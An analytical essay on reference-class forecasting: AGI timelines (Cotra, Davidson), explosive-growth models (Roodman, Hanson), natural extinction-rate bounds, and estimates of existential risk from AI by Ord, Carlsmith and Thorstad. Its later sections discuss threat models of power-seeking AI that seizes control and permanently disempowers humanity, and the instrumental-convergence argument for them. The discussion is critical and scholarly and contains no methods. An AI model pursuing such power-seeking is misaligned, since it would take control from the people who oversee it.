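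Her choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. Alexander reports that the high and low ones roughly cancel, and that using only a brain-sized system with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Critics had heavily attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted them and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, which Alexander thinks has not happened. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast really depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, continuing to hold. Nostalgebraist's remark, made almost in passing, that the estimate of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers turned out to be the better criticism.

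Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices instead of distributions, which made the forecast too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. Using a range of growth rates from 30% to 200% a year would have given those dates a much higher probability.

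Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late, but AGI has not arrived, so he is comparing it with current opinion. Crox's data test the growth rates, but not whether twelve orders of magnitude is the right distance. The corrected date of 2030 fits what many forecasters now believe, but this is weak support for the model because some of them based that belief on the same growth in computing and algorithms.

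### Capability evidence outside the prior

Davidson deliberately left the abilities of AI systems out of his prior, so the omission is a fault only if someone treats the prior as a complete forecast. The omission matters more now that progress depends less on record-breaking training runs. According to the Anthropic statement relayed by backslashN, some 2026 Claude models trained with 10^26 FLOP or less advanced the frontier. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, Davidson's compute rule has counted no trials since July 2025, a period that includes the wave of AI results in mathematics.

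Other measures point to faster progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, this loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than from 2022 to early 2026.

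Even this measure misses part of the change, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

To use the acceleration as evidence, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it was if AGI arrives by 2036 and how likely it was if AGI does not. If her estimates are 60% and 20%, the likelihood ratio is 3. The four compute methods now give an average probability of about 10% for a 2036 run of 7 × 10^29 FLOP, and a ratio of 3 would raise that to 25%. She cannot use the compute record to check whether 20% is right. If she also assumed a larger 2036 run because of the acceleration, she would have to reduce the ratio to avoid counting part of the evidence twice.

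## World output history as a prior for explosive growth

After studying when AGI might arrive, Davidson examined one of its possible effects, explosive growth, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year and estimates the chance of it happening by 2100. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. Its last doubling took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

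Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A forecaster who extends that trend, and adds a little for population growth and for poorer countries catching up, will expect world growth of about 3% a year or less and consider 30% almost impossible. The growth rate of total world output, however, first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each of these rates was far above any seen before, so a forecaster who starts with this longer record has less reason to rule out another tenfold rise.

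Most economists start with the shorter record. In the survey that Davidson relies on, every respondent was at least 90% sure that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He thinks the shape of their answers implies a chance of explosive growth well below 1%. He may be reading too much into an average, since eighty years of growth at 2% followed by ten at 30% would average only 4.8%. The survey also showed respondents growth data only for 1900–2000 and didn't mention AI.

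### Roodman's model

Roodman built his series for world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he used a population of 4 million and an income of $400 a year per person, which is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This gives a world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. Output rises to $78 billion in the year 1, $274 billion in 1500, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Income estimates don't exist for most dates before 1500, so Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population.

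His model, put informally, is

> growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. The estimate of δ is close to zero.

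The economic argument for a positive B is that many people can use the same idea at once. Roodman illustrates this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his account for general readers, with a world that doubles its workers, machines and skills in a generation, which doubles output. If technology doubles too, each worker and machine becomes twice as productive, so output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to reinvest, so it expands faster than the last.

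Growth of this kind reaches infinity in finite time because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that B is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years. The next takes 50 years, then 25, and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 200 years. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the previous one. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the later ones would take

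> 13 + 8.8 + 6.0 + 4.1 + … = 41 years

and output would become infinite in 2060.

Roodman's fitted model gives an earlier date, with a median of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years on either side. At 2019's level of output, his equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%. The model attributes the shortfall to chance and predicts an immediate return to 7%, whereas the calculation above starts from the actual 2.9%.

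The random shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. When Roodman ran the model many times from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one run and had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. In runs starting from 2019, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

That figure assumes that the model is exactly right, so it is unsuitable as a probability. Roodman, who does not expect infinite output, takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could accelerate sharply, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. In one of his simulations, output takes off, but growth uses up natural resources and output soon plunges to zero.

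### Predicting later output from earlier output

Actual world output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Roodman had fitted the model to the same data, which makes this match weaker evidence for the model. He therefore also fitted it to only the data up to each date and checked how well it predicted the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, the chance that three particular observations in a row would all exceed the 90th percentile would be 1 in 1,000, and the chance of such a run anywhere among his 14 test dates would be at most about 1 in 100. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

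Adding 19 years of data to a series that ended in 2000 also moved the median year of explosion 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047.

Davidson built a simpler model to deal with this. It starts from the current growth rate. Each time output rises by a given factor, the growth rate changes by an amount drawn at random from the changes that accompanied past rises of the same size, with recent ones weighted more heavily. The median date for 30% growth becomes 2093, compared with 2043 in Roodman's model. Davidson's model gives a 10% chance of 30% growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. He suspects that the model overcorrects, because it allows no return to the longer trend.

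### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

The same history also fits a pattern of a few sudden jumps in the growth rate. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as three modes of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode followed this pattern, output would double in about 70 days instead of 19 years. Hanson said the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century. World output has grown about 185-fold since 1700, so the industrial mode could be nearing its end. But this pattern is based on only two transitions between modes.

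A forecaster who accepts Hanson's account should expect slower growth than Roodman predicts until a new mode begins, and possibly much faster growth afterwards, as AI Impacts observes in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found little support for the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological data that economists had not used before were, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim. Garfinkel also thought Kremer's theory gave innovation too large a role in growth before modern times. He argued that a single transition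 around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well, so there was less reason to expect another acceleration.

One commenter agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the population estimate for year 1 could change the result. But he replied that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against smooth acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than Roodman's model predicts. The reliable data, which begin around 1500, show growth speeding up over several centuries. A model with three steady growth rates fits that pattern badly, even though it has more parameters to adjust. Another commenter was less persuaded by the argument about parameters, and found specific stories about sudden changes more convincing than general ones about accumulating knowledge.

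Roodman uses the same source for ancient population as Kremer, so Garfinkel's complaint about the data applies to him too, but his forecast does not depend much on the ancient figures. When he cut his oldest output figures by nearly two thirds, and the later ones by progressively less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising the oldest figures 2.7-fold moved it to 2043. These tests check what happens if the ancient estimates are all too high or all too low, but not if their errors vary from one estimate to the next. Garfinkel also mainly disputed the claim that the growth rate is proportional to output, which means that B is 1. Roodman's claim is weaker, because any positive B eventually produces an explosion.

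Kremer had one piece of evidence that does not come from ancient growth rates. He compared five regions that had been isolated from each other and found that their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. If population had no effect on invention, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. The likelihood ratio in favour of Kremer's theory is much lower than 120, because Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain part of the match. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that the historical growth data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

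The dispute matters less for a forecast to 2100 than it appears. A forecaster who believes growth has come in jumps can count two, farming and industry, and needs a reason to think there will be no third. If she applies Laplace's rule to the 120 centuries since 10,000 BCE, the chance of a jump in the next century is 3/122, or 2.5%. If she instead counts the roughly fifteen times output has doubled since then, the chance of a jump during the next doubling is 3/17, or about 18%. World output will double about three more times by 2100 if it grows by 2.5% a year, which makes the chance of a jump by then 42%. The choice of what to count matters more than most of the evidence, as it did in the exchange between MacAskill and Ord.

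### Why growth stopped accelerating

The growth rate of world output took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern had continued, the next tenfold rise would have taken about fifty years, and growth would have reached 30% by the 1950s.

Davidson's explanation is that a feedback loop broke. For most of history, better ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, so higher output made people richer but no longer increased their number. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

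In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that this explanation fits the most plausible theories of steady growth. In those theories, ideas get harder to find, so income per person grows at a constant rate only if the population keeps growing steadily. The same theories predict that growth will accelerate whenever higher output leads to more people, and that it will slow this century as population growth slows. Davidson considers it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately sustained the steady growth of the past century.

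An alternative explanation is that research became much less productive in the twentieth century. Davidson doubts that this was decisive, because in several growth models output would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even with research getting harder at the observed rate.

The recent record may point to slower growth for another reason. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. An annual gain of 2 points is 2% growth when productivity is 100, but only 1% when it is 200. They also found that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than exponential growth. A forecaster who starts with their result will consider 30% growth even less likely than one who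 extends a steady 2%.

### How AI could restore the feedback

If AI systems could do any job that people do, and more cheaply, companies could turn output directly into more workers. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can replace any human worker. Higher output would pay for more robots, which would produce more goods and more ideas, and the old feedback loop would start again without needing population growth.

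The same result follows if AI counts as capital instead of labour. At present, each extra machine adds less when the number of workers is fixed. A firm that keeps buying laptops eventually has nobody to use them. AI that replaced both the laptop and its user would remove that limit. Davidson found that many standard growth models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour this well, including models designed to explain steady growth. These models allow for ideas getting harder to find.

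This gives forecasters a reason to take the long record seriously again, but only if such AI arrives. Davidson estimates a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be AI able to do everything a top human worker could do remotely. He uses 2080 because growth might take two decades to build up. His estimate is a weighted average of Cotra's model (70%), surveys of AI researchers (15%) and his own AGI prior (15%). If the AI arrives, he sees an 80% chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. If it doesn't arrive, he gives explosive growth a 2% chance.

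> with the AI: 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 27%
>
> without it: 0.55 × 0.02 = 1%

The total is 28%, which he rounds to about 30%. This estimate appears in an appendix and is for output *per person* growing by more than 30% a year for over ten years, which is slightly stricter than his usual definition. In the main text he says only that the probability is above 10%. He admits that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

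### The implied ratios

The table shows how far each starting point is from Davidson's two figures.

| Starting point | Explosive growth by 2100 | Ratio to reach 10% | Ratio to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' survey, read generously | 1% | 11 | 42 |
| Two past jumps, counted by century | 2.5% | 4.4 | 17 |
| Two past jumps, counted by doubling | 42% | 1/7 | 1/1.7 |
| Davidson's adjusted version of Roodman's model | about 50% | 1/9 | 1/2.3 |
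| Roodman's model | over 90% | below 1/81 | below 1/21 |

The priors all come from the history of economic growth, but the odds they give for explosive growth differ by a factor of nearly 900. A forecaster who starts from the economists' prior needs strong evidence to expect explosive growth, while one who starts from Roodman's needs strong evidence to rule it out.

The ratio of 42 looks too large to rest on arguments from growth models, because nobody has been able to test those models in an economy where AI can replace every worker. But the 1% is a poor measure of what economists would say if asked about such an economy. Davidson's own figures make a better comparison. He gives explosive growth a 2% chance without such AI and a 60% chance with it. He has to justify that gap with growth theory, and his main support is that theories in which ideas drive growth explain both the long acceleration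 and the steady growth since.

Slow growth since 1960 probably isn't strong enough evidence against explosive growth to justify the likelihood ratio of 1/21. If falling birth rates caused the slowdown, it would have happened whether or not AI later restarts the acceleration, so its likelihood ratio for explosive growth by 2100 is close to 1. Davidson's estimate is so much lower than Roodman's because Davidson's model requires AI that can replace people before growth becomes fast, while in Roodman's a large economy is enough.

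This also limits how far progress in AI can raise the forecast. If a forecaster now gave AI of this kind a 90% chance of arriving by 2080, twice Davidson's figure, her probability of explosive growth would rise from 28% to 54%, and the odds would roughly triple. Even if she became certain that the AI would arrive, her probability could not exceed 60% unless she also changed her mind about the economics. And if she had started with Roodman's trend because she expected AI to continue it, this update would count AI twice.

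### Bottlenecks and current growth

Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would produce 30% growth. One argument, which Davidson takes from a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is that a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could limit growth across the economy. For example, people may want a human carer however good the machines are.

Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and the tasks machines cannot do take up a tenth of all working time. Once machines do the rest, everyone can move into the remaining tasks, and output can rise tenfold before it reaches the new limit. At 30% growth a year, that takes almost nine years. A bottleneck of this size would therefore prevent permanent explosive growth but still allow growth that nearly meets Davidson's ten-year criterion. If the remaining tasks took up half of working time, output could only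 double.

Other obstacles include regulation, the supply of raw materials, the time that physical experiments take and the speed at which people adapt. Davidson replies that the rewards for removing them would be enormous, and that it might be enough for a single country to do so. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and some businesses already grow by 30% a year. The comparison with China is weak, because China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson did little research on bottlenecks and gives only rough probabilities. He puts the chance that one of them prevents 30% growth at less than 50% in the main text and at about 25% in the appendix. Using 50% instead of 25% in the calculation above would lower his forecast from 28% to 19%.

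Growth figures so far show no sign of an explosion. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's economic predictions, found that real output grew by more than 3.5% in only two years, 2004 (at the start of the housing bubble) and 2021 (during the recovery from the pandemic). World output has kept growing by about 3% a year since Roodman's data end, whereas his equation implies about 8% for an economy of the present size.

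These figures are strong evidence against an explosion on Roodman's schedule, which requires growth to be well above 3% by now, but much weaker evidence against one in the second half of the century. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in economic data and did not find them, and Davidson concluded in 2021 that an explosion was unlikely within about twenty years. But in the models Davidson studied, growth speeds up only once AI is rapidly automating a very wide range of work, including research. Until then, the models predict growth close to today's, whether or not an explosion follows.

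## From natural extinction rates to AI risk estimates of one in ten

Forecasters can count past economic accelerations, but human extinction has never happened, so they have to estimate its base rate from how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to set an upper bound on the extinction rate from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Their method also covers hazards that nobody has identified, because our ancestors had to survive those too.

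### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

Suppose that humanity faces the same small chance μ of natural extinction every year, which is roughly how extinction works for many kinds of animal in the fossil record. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia date from about 195,000 years ago, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set t at 200,000 in their most cautious case. Two possible rates give

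> μ = 1 in 87,000 a year: e^(−2.3) = 0.1
>
> μ = 1 in 14,000 a year: e^(−14) = about 0.000001

If the yearly extinction risk were close to zero, humanity would almost certainly have survived to the present. Its survival is therefore about ten times as likely under a near-zero risk as under a risk of 1 in 87,000, and about a million times as likely as under a risk of 1 in 14,000. An earlier starting date for humanity gives tighter bounds on the risk.

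| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly rate ten times less likely than near-zero risk | Same rate per century | Yearly rate a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 2,560 | 1 in 42,000 |
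| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits. A risk of zero fits the record best, so the record alone cannot show how far below them the true rate is. Data on other species help estimate it. One of the higher estimates for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 5,600 a century. The median lifespan of human-like species, corrected for gaps in the fossil record, is about 970,000 years, which implies about 1 in 14,000 a century if the risk is constant.

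The frequency of known disasters is also consistent with the bounds, with one apparent exception. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years, almost as often as the loosest bound allows for extinction and far more often than the tighter bounds allow. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago, so eruptions of this size probably do not threaten the species.

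### The objection that only survivors can look

Anyone who studies this record belongs to a species that survived. If a species takes 200,000 years to produce scientists, they will always find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous their planet is, so the record would contain no information about the risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by recalculating the likelihood on the condition that observers exist. In their simplest model, the ability to study the past has a constant chance of appearing each year. If that chance is high, the original bounds hold. As it shrinks towards zero, the likelihood of a rate μ becomes

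> (1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the extra factor is about 15, which hardly matters when the original likelihood was one in a million. The bound of 1 in 14,000 rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 rises to roughly 1 in 52,000.

The correction is small because a high extinction risk would also mean that observers appear earlier. If a species typically lasts 1,000 years and would need a million years, on average, to develop science, nearly all such species die out first. The rare ones that succeed do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short record of survival.

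The argument fails if science cannot appear early. If science takes exactly 195,000 years to develop, only the last 5,000 of humanity's 200,000 years of survival count as evidence. The paper rejects this model as overconfident. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million), and a defender of the model would have to think unusually early science even less likely. Archaeology gives some support for the possibility of early science, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

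Art is very different from fossil dating, so this is only modest support. The figures for other mammals are more reassuring, because their extinctions have little to do with whether people exist to count them.

### Why the factor of 1,100 is not a likelihood ratio

Ord, one of the paper's authors, put the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century in *The Precipice*. His estimate for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, is 1 in 10. The odds are 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 9, so they differ by a factor of

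> (1/9) / (1/9,999) = 1,111

Informal arguments about an unbuilt technology could not justify a likelihood ratio that large.

But Ord estimated the AI risk separately, rather than starting at 1 in 10,000 and updating. The natural rate comes from some 2,000 centuries in which no AI existed. The chance of surviving those centuries is the same whether advanced AI later proves safe or deadly, so the record has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. If geologists discovered that supervolcanoes are much rarer than they thought, the estimate of natural risk would fall but the estimate of AI risk would not change. Adding the two risks gives a total of about 10.01%. The factor of 1,100 therefore mostly measures the difference between centuries with AI and centuries without it.

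Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also apply their bounds only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They mention President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year. That is more than four times their loosest bound, 1 in 14,000, and more than 250 times their tightest, 1 in 870,000.

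In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked Ord whether the survival record is evidence about dangers that people create. He thought it was weak evidence. People may have survived past changes in climate partly because they are resilient, and some of that resilience would help against new threats. This is a reason to lower the AI estimate, though probably not by much.

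The two estimates also concern different outcomes. Snyder-Beattie's team bounded the rate of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* explains that extinction requires a catastrophe to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit. Ord's 1 in 10 is for existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He said in an interview that he does not claim AI is an extinction risk, since a hostile AI might find people interesting and keep them alive. A forecaster estimating the chance of extinction from AI should therefore start below 10%, even if she agrees with Ord.

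### How Ord reaches one in ten

Ord describes his figure as the product of two judgements: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future.

Ord bases the first judgement on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys. An extract from his book in Nautilus cites a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Taken literally, that supports a figure above 50% for the whole century. In the later survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date was 2047. But even certainty about the first judgement would only raise Ord's total from 10% to 20%, multiplying the odds by 2.25. Progress in AI could raise his estimate further only if it also changed the second judgement.

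That second judgement has much less support. Ord argues that people's intelligence and ability to cooperate give them control over the fate of orangutans and blackbirds, and that a more capable AI would take this position from them. He adds that researchers trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult. Both are reasons for concern, but neither indicates 20% in particular. Ord accepts that someone could reasonably put the total at 2%, a change that requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1/5.

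His interviewers asked whether such uncertainty calls for a low starting estimate that only strong evidence should raise. Ord replied that demanding proof may serve a purpose in scientific debate, but that a forecaster should use a realistic prior. Arden Koehler objected that this would leave people worrying about everything they do not understand. Ord agreed that a danger needs some positive argument in its favour, and said he would be far less concerned about AI without the comparison with human dominance and the arguments about AI seeking control. His 10% prior already includes those arguments, so anyone who adopts it and then raises it because of them counts them twice.

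It is also unclear which catastrophes Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers. He concentrates on an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow transfer of power to machines and deliberate misuse. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* leaves open whether the estimate includes these other two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power in ways its makers did not intend. His longer calculation shows where the disagreements lie. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

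| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
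| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from research at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion. The rest come mostly from reasoning about incentives and engineering. For the third premise, Carlsmith expects fully aligned AI to be very hard to build, but he thinks that ordinary testing would reveal many problems and that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. For the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that the world might still stop the systems responsible after suffering such damage.

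Given Carlsmith's first premise, that people can build the AI, the probabilities of his other five premises multiply to 7.9%. Ord's comparable figure is 20%. Their definitions and deadlines differ, but most of the gap between their estimates concerns what happens once people can build the AI, and neither has a historical frequency to rely on for that.

Carlsmith is open about how uncertain his numbers are. Low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. He also reports two doubts from the outside view: the story feels like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discusses it with are already worried about it. He tried to adjust for both but does not say by how much.

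In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, which implies a likelihood ratio of at least 2. He did not publish new figures for the premises. Even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%, so shorter timelines alone could hardly explain the change. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that bypass one of the premises.

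### Other starting points

Ord's comparison with other animals can supply an actual frequency. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 of the 29,400 vertebrate species it analyzed have disappeared since 1900. That is 1.8%, or about 1.5% a century, compared with a natural rate of 0.02% a century over the past two million years. Sharing the planet with people has thus multiplied these animals' extinction rate by about 75, a large factor but well below 1,100. The large animals that Freitas-Groff examined had a much higher rate, 6.7% in fifty years.

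If the question is about losing control rather than extinction, the animal record supports a figure far above 1.5%. Most vertebrate species have survived the rise of humans so far, but very few have any control over their future. Carlsmith makes this point about chimpanzees, which are disempowered even though no single person or institution rules the world. He also explains that the comparison is weak because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and because chimpanzees did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people choose how to build and train AI.

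Nuclear weapons are a closer match in one respect, because people made them. The world has had them for 81 years without extinction. If we treat each year as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of extinction in the next century of

> 100 / (82 + 100) = 55%

Hardly anyone would accept that figure. As in Davidson's example, the rule starts with a 50% chance in the first year, and the record is too short to correct it. If we start instead with the 1 in 3,000 chance from the Kennedy calculation, the answer is 3.1%, compared with 3.2% without the 81 years of survival. So the nuclear record is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, and the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

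Another class contains technologies that people once feared would end humanity. In *Blog update* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad suggests several cases that might belong in it, including past overestimates of the danger from self-replicating nanobots and the wider history of technology panics. He also mentions Petra Kosonen's argument that current predictions of catastrophe are likely to fail because past ones did. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list. If it held twenty technologies, none of which had caused extinction, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 22 chance of causing extinction. A list of a hundred would give about 1 in 100.

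Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody has built the kind of self-replicating nanobot people feared, so we don't know whether it would be harmless. And if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. The reasoning about early observers limits this second problem, because if such technologies were very dangerous, most people asking the question would be asking it after only one or two of them.

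The table applies the same evidence to each starting point. The likelihood ratio of 10 is invented, and represents whatever a forecaster learns about AI beyond the features that put it in the reference class. The animal and technology rows assume that someone builds AI more capable than people this century, so a forecaster who gives that a 50% chance should halve the results in those rows.

| Starting point | Prior for a century | Posterior with a ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
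|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction (Ord) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,111 |
| Vertebrates since 1900 | 1.5% | 13% | 7.3 |
| Nuclear record, starting at 1 in 3,000 | 3.1% | 25% | 3.4 |
| Twenty feared technologies, Laplace's rule | 4.5% | 32% | 2.3 |
| Nuclear record, Laplace's rule | 55% | 92% | 1/11 |

An estimate of 10% looks excessive only against the first row, the one class whose members never faced a danger resembling AI. Of the other classes, the animal class is the most informative because it contains thousands of cases and some actual extinctions. But it already includes the fact that the newcomer is more capable, so that fact cannot be counted again in the evidence for the factor of 10.

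### Inflated estimates and long arguments

Thorstad's main criticism is of the argument for AI risk itself. Carlsmith and Ord both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, because it helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, which none of the leading defences establishes. In an earlier criticism of Carlsmith's report, he accepted that more power would help almost any agent, including a toddler or a toad, but argued that this doesn't mean the agent will try to take power from all of humanity.

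This is a serious objection to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. When Thorstad reviewed the report, he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, and his total was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. That total is harder to defend than the objection. When an argument fails, a forecaster drops its likelihood ratio and returns to her prior. Even the lowest starting point in the table is 500 times higher than Thorstad's total, so he needs evidence that AI will be safe, as well as flaws in the case that it will be dangerous.

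Other critics think Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small. People hesitate to give premises very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 90% cannot get past 53% with six premises, however strong the evidence. Small errors also compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities should be a tenth higher (71.5% instead of 65%, for instance), the total rises from 5.1% to 8.3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy.

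Carlsmith accepts much of this. He adds that people may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and that catastrophe could happen even if one premise is false, for which he would add a percentage point or two. His reply is that some outcomes do depend on several conditions, and that a forecast with fewer premises may only hide them. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises:

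> 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%

The agreement is not much reassurance, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones.

Carlsmith's reviewers offer a better test of whether multiplying a long chain of premises understates the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so the premises left out a large part of the risk he saw. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the risk above 77%, thought the argument should instead list the things that must all go right for people to survive. The worry about long chains is therefore a good reason to think 5% understates the risk Carlsmith himself believed in. It cannot explain why other reviewers using the same premises put the risk below 1%, or why superforecasters also gave much lower figures.

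### Reassessments since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord called the picture for AI "mixed" and gave no new number. He explained that he had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved far. Any probability from about 3% to 32% rounds to 1 in 10, so the evidence since 2020 could have had a likelihood ratio as high as 4, or as low as 0.3, without changing the published figure.

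Some of the changes Ord described were reassuring. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to defeat opponents without learning anything about human values. Language models were not inherently agents, and they had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. He thought their abilities might level off near those of the people who wrote their training text. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously. But the largest technology companies were now racing each other, and he feared this would push AI developers into riskier releases.

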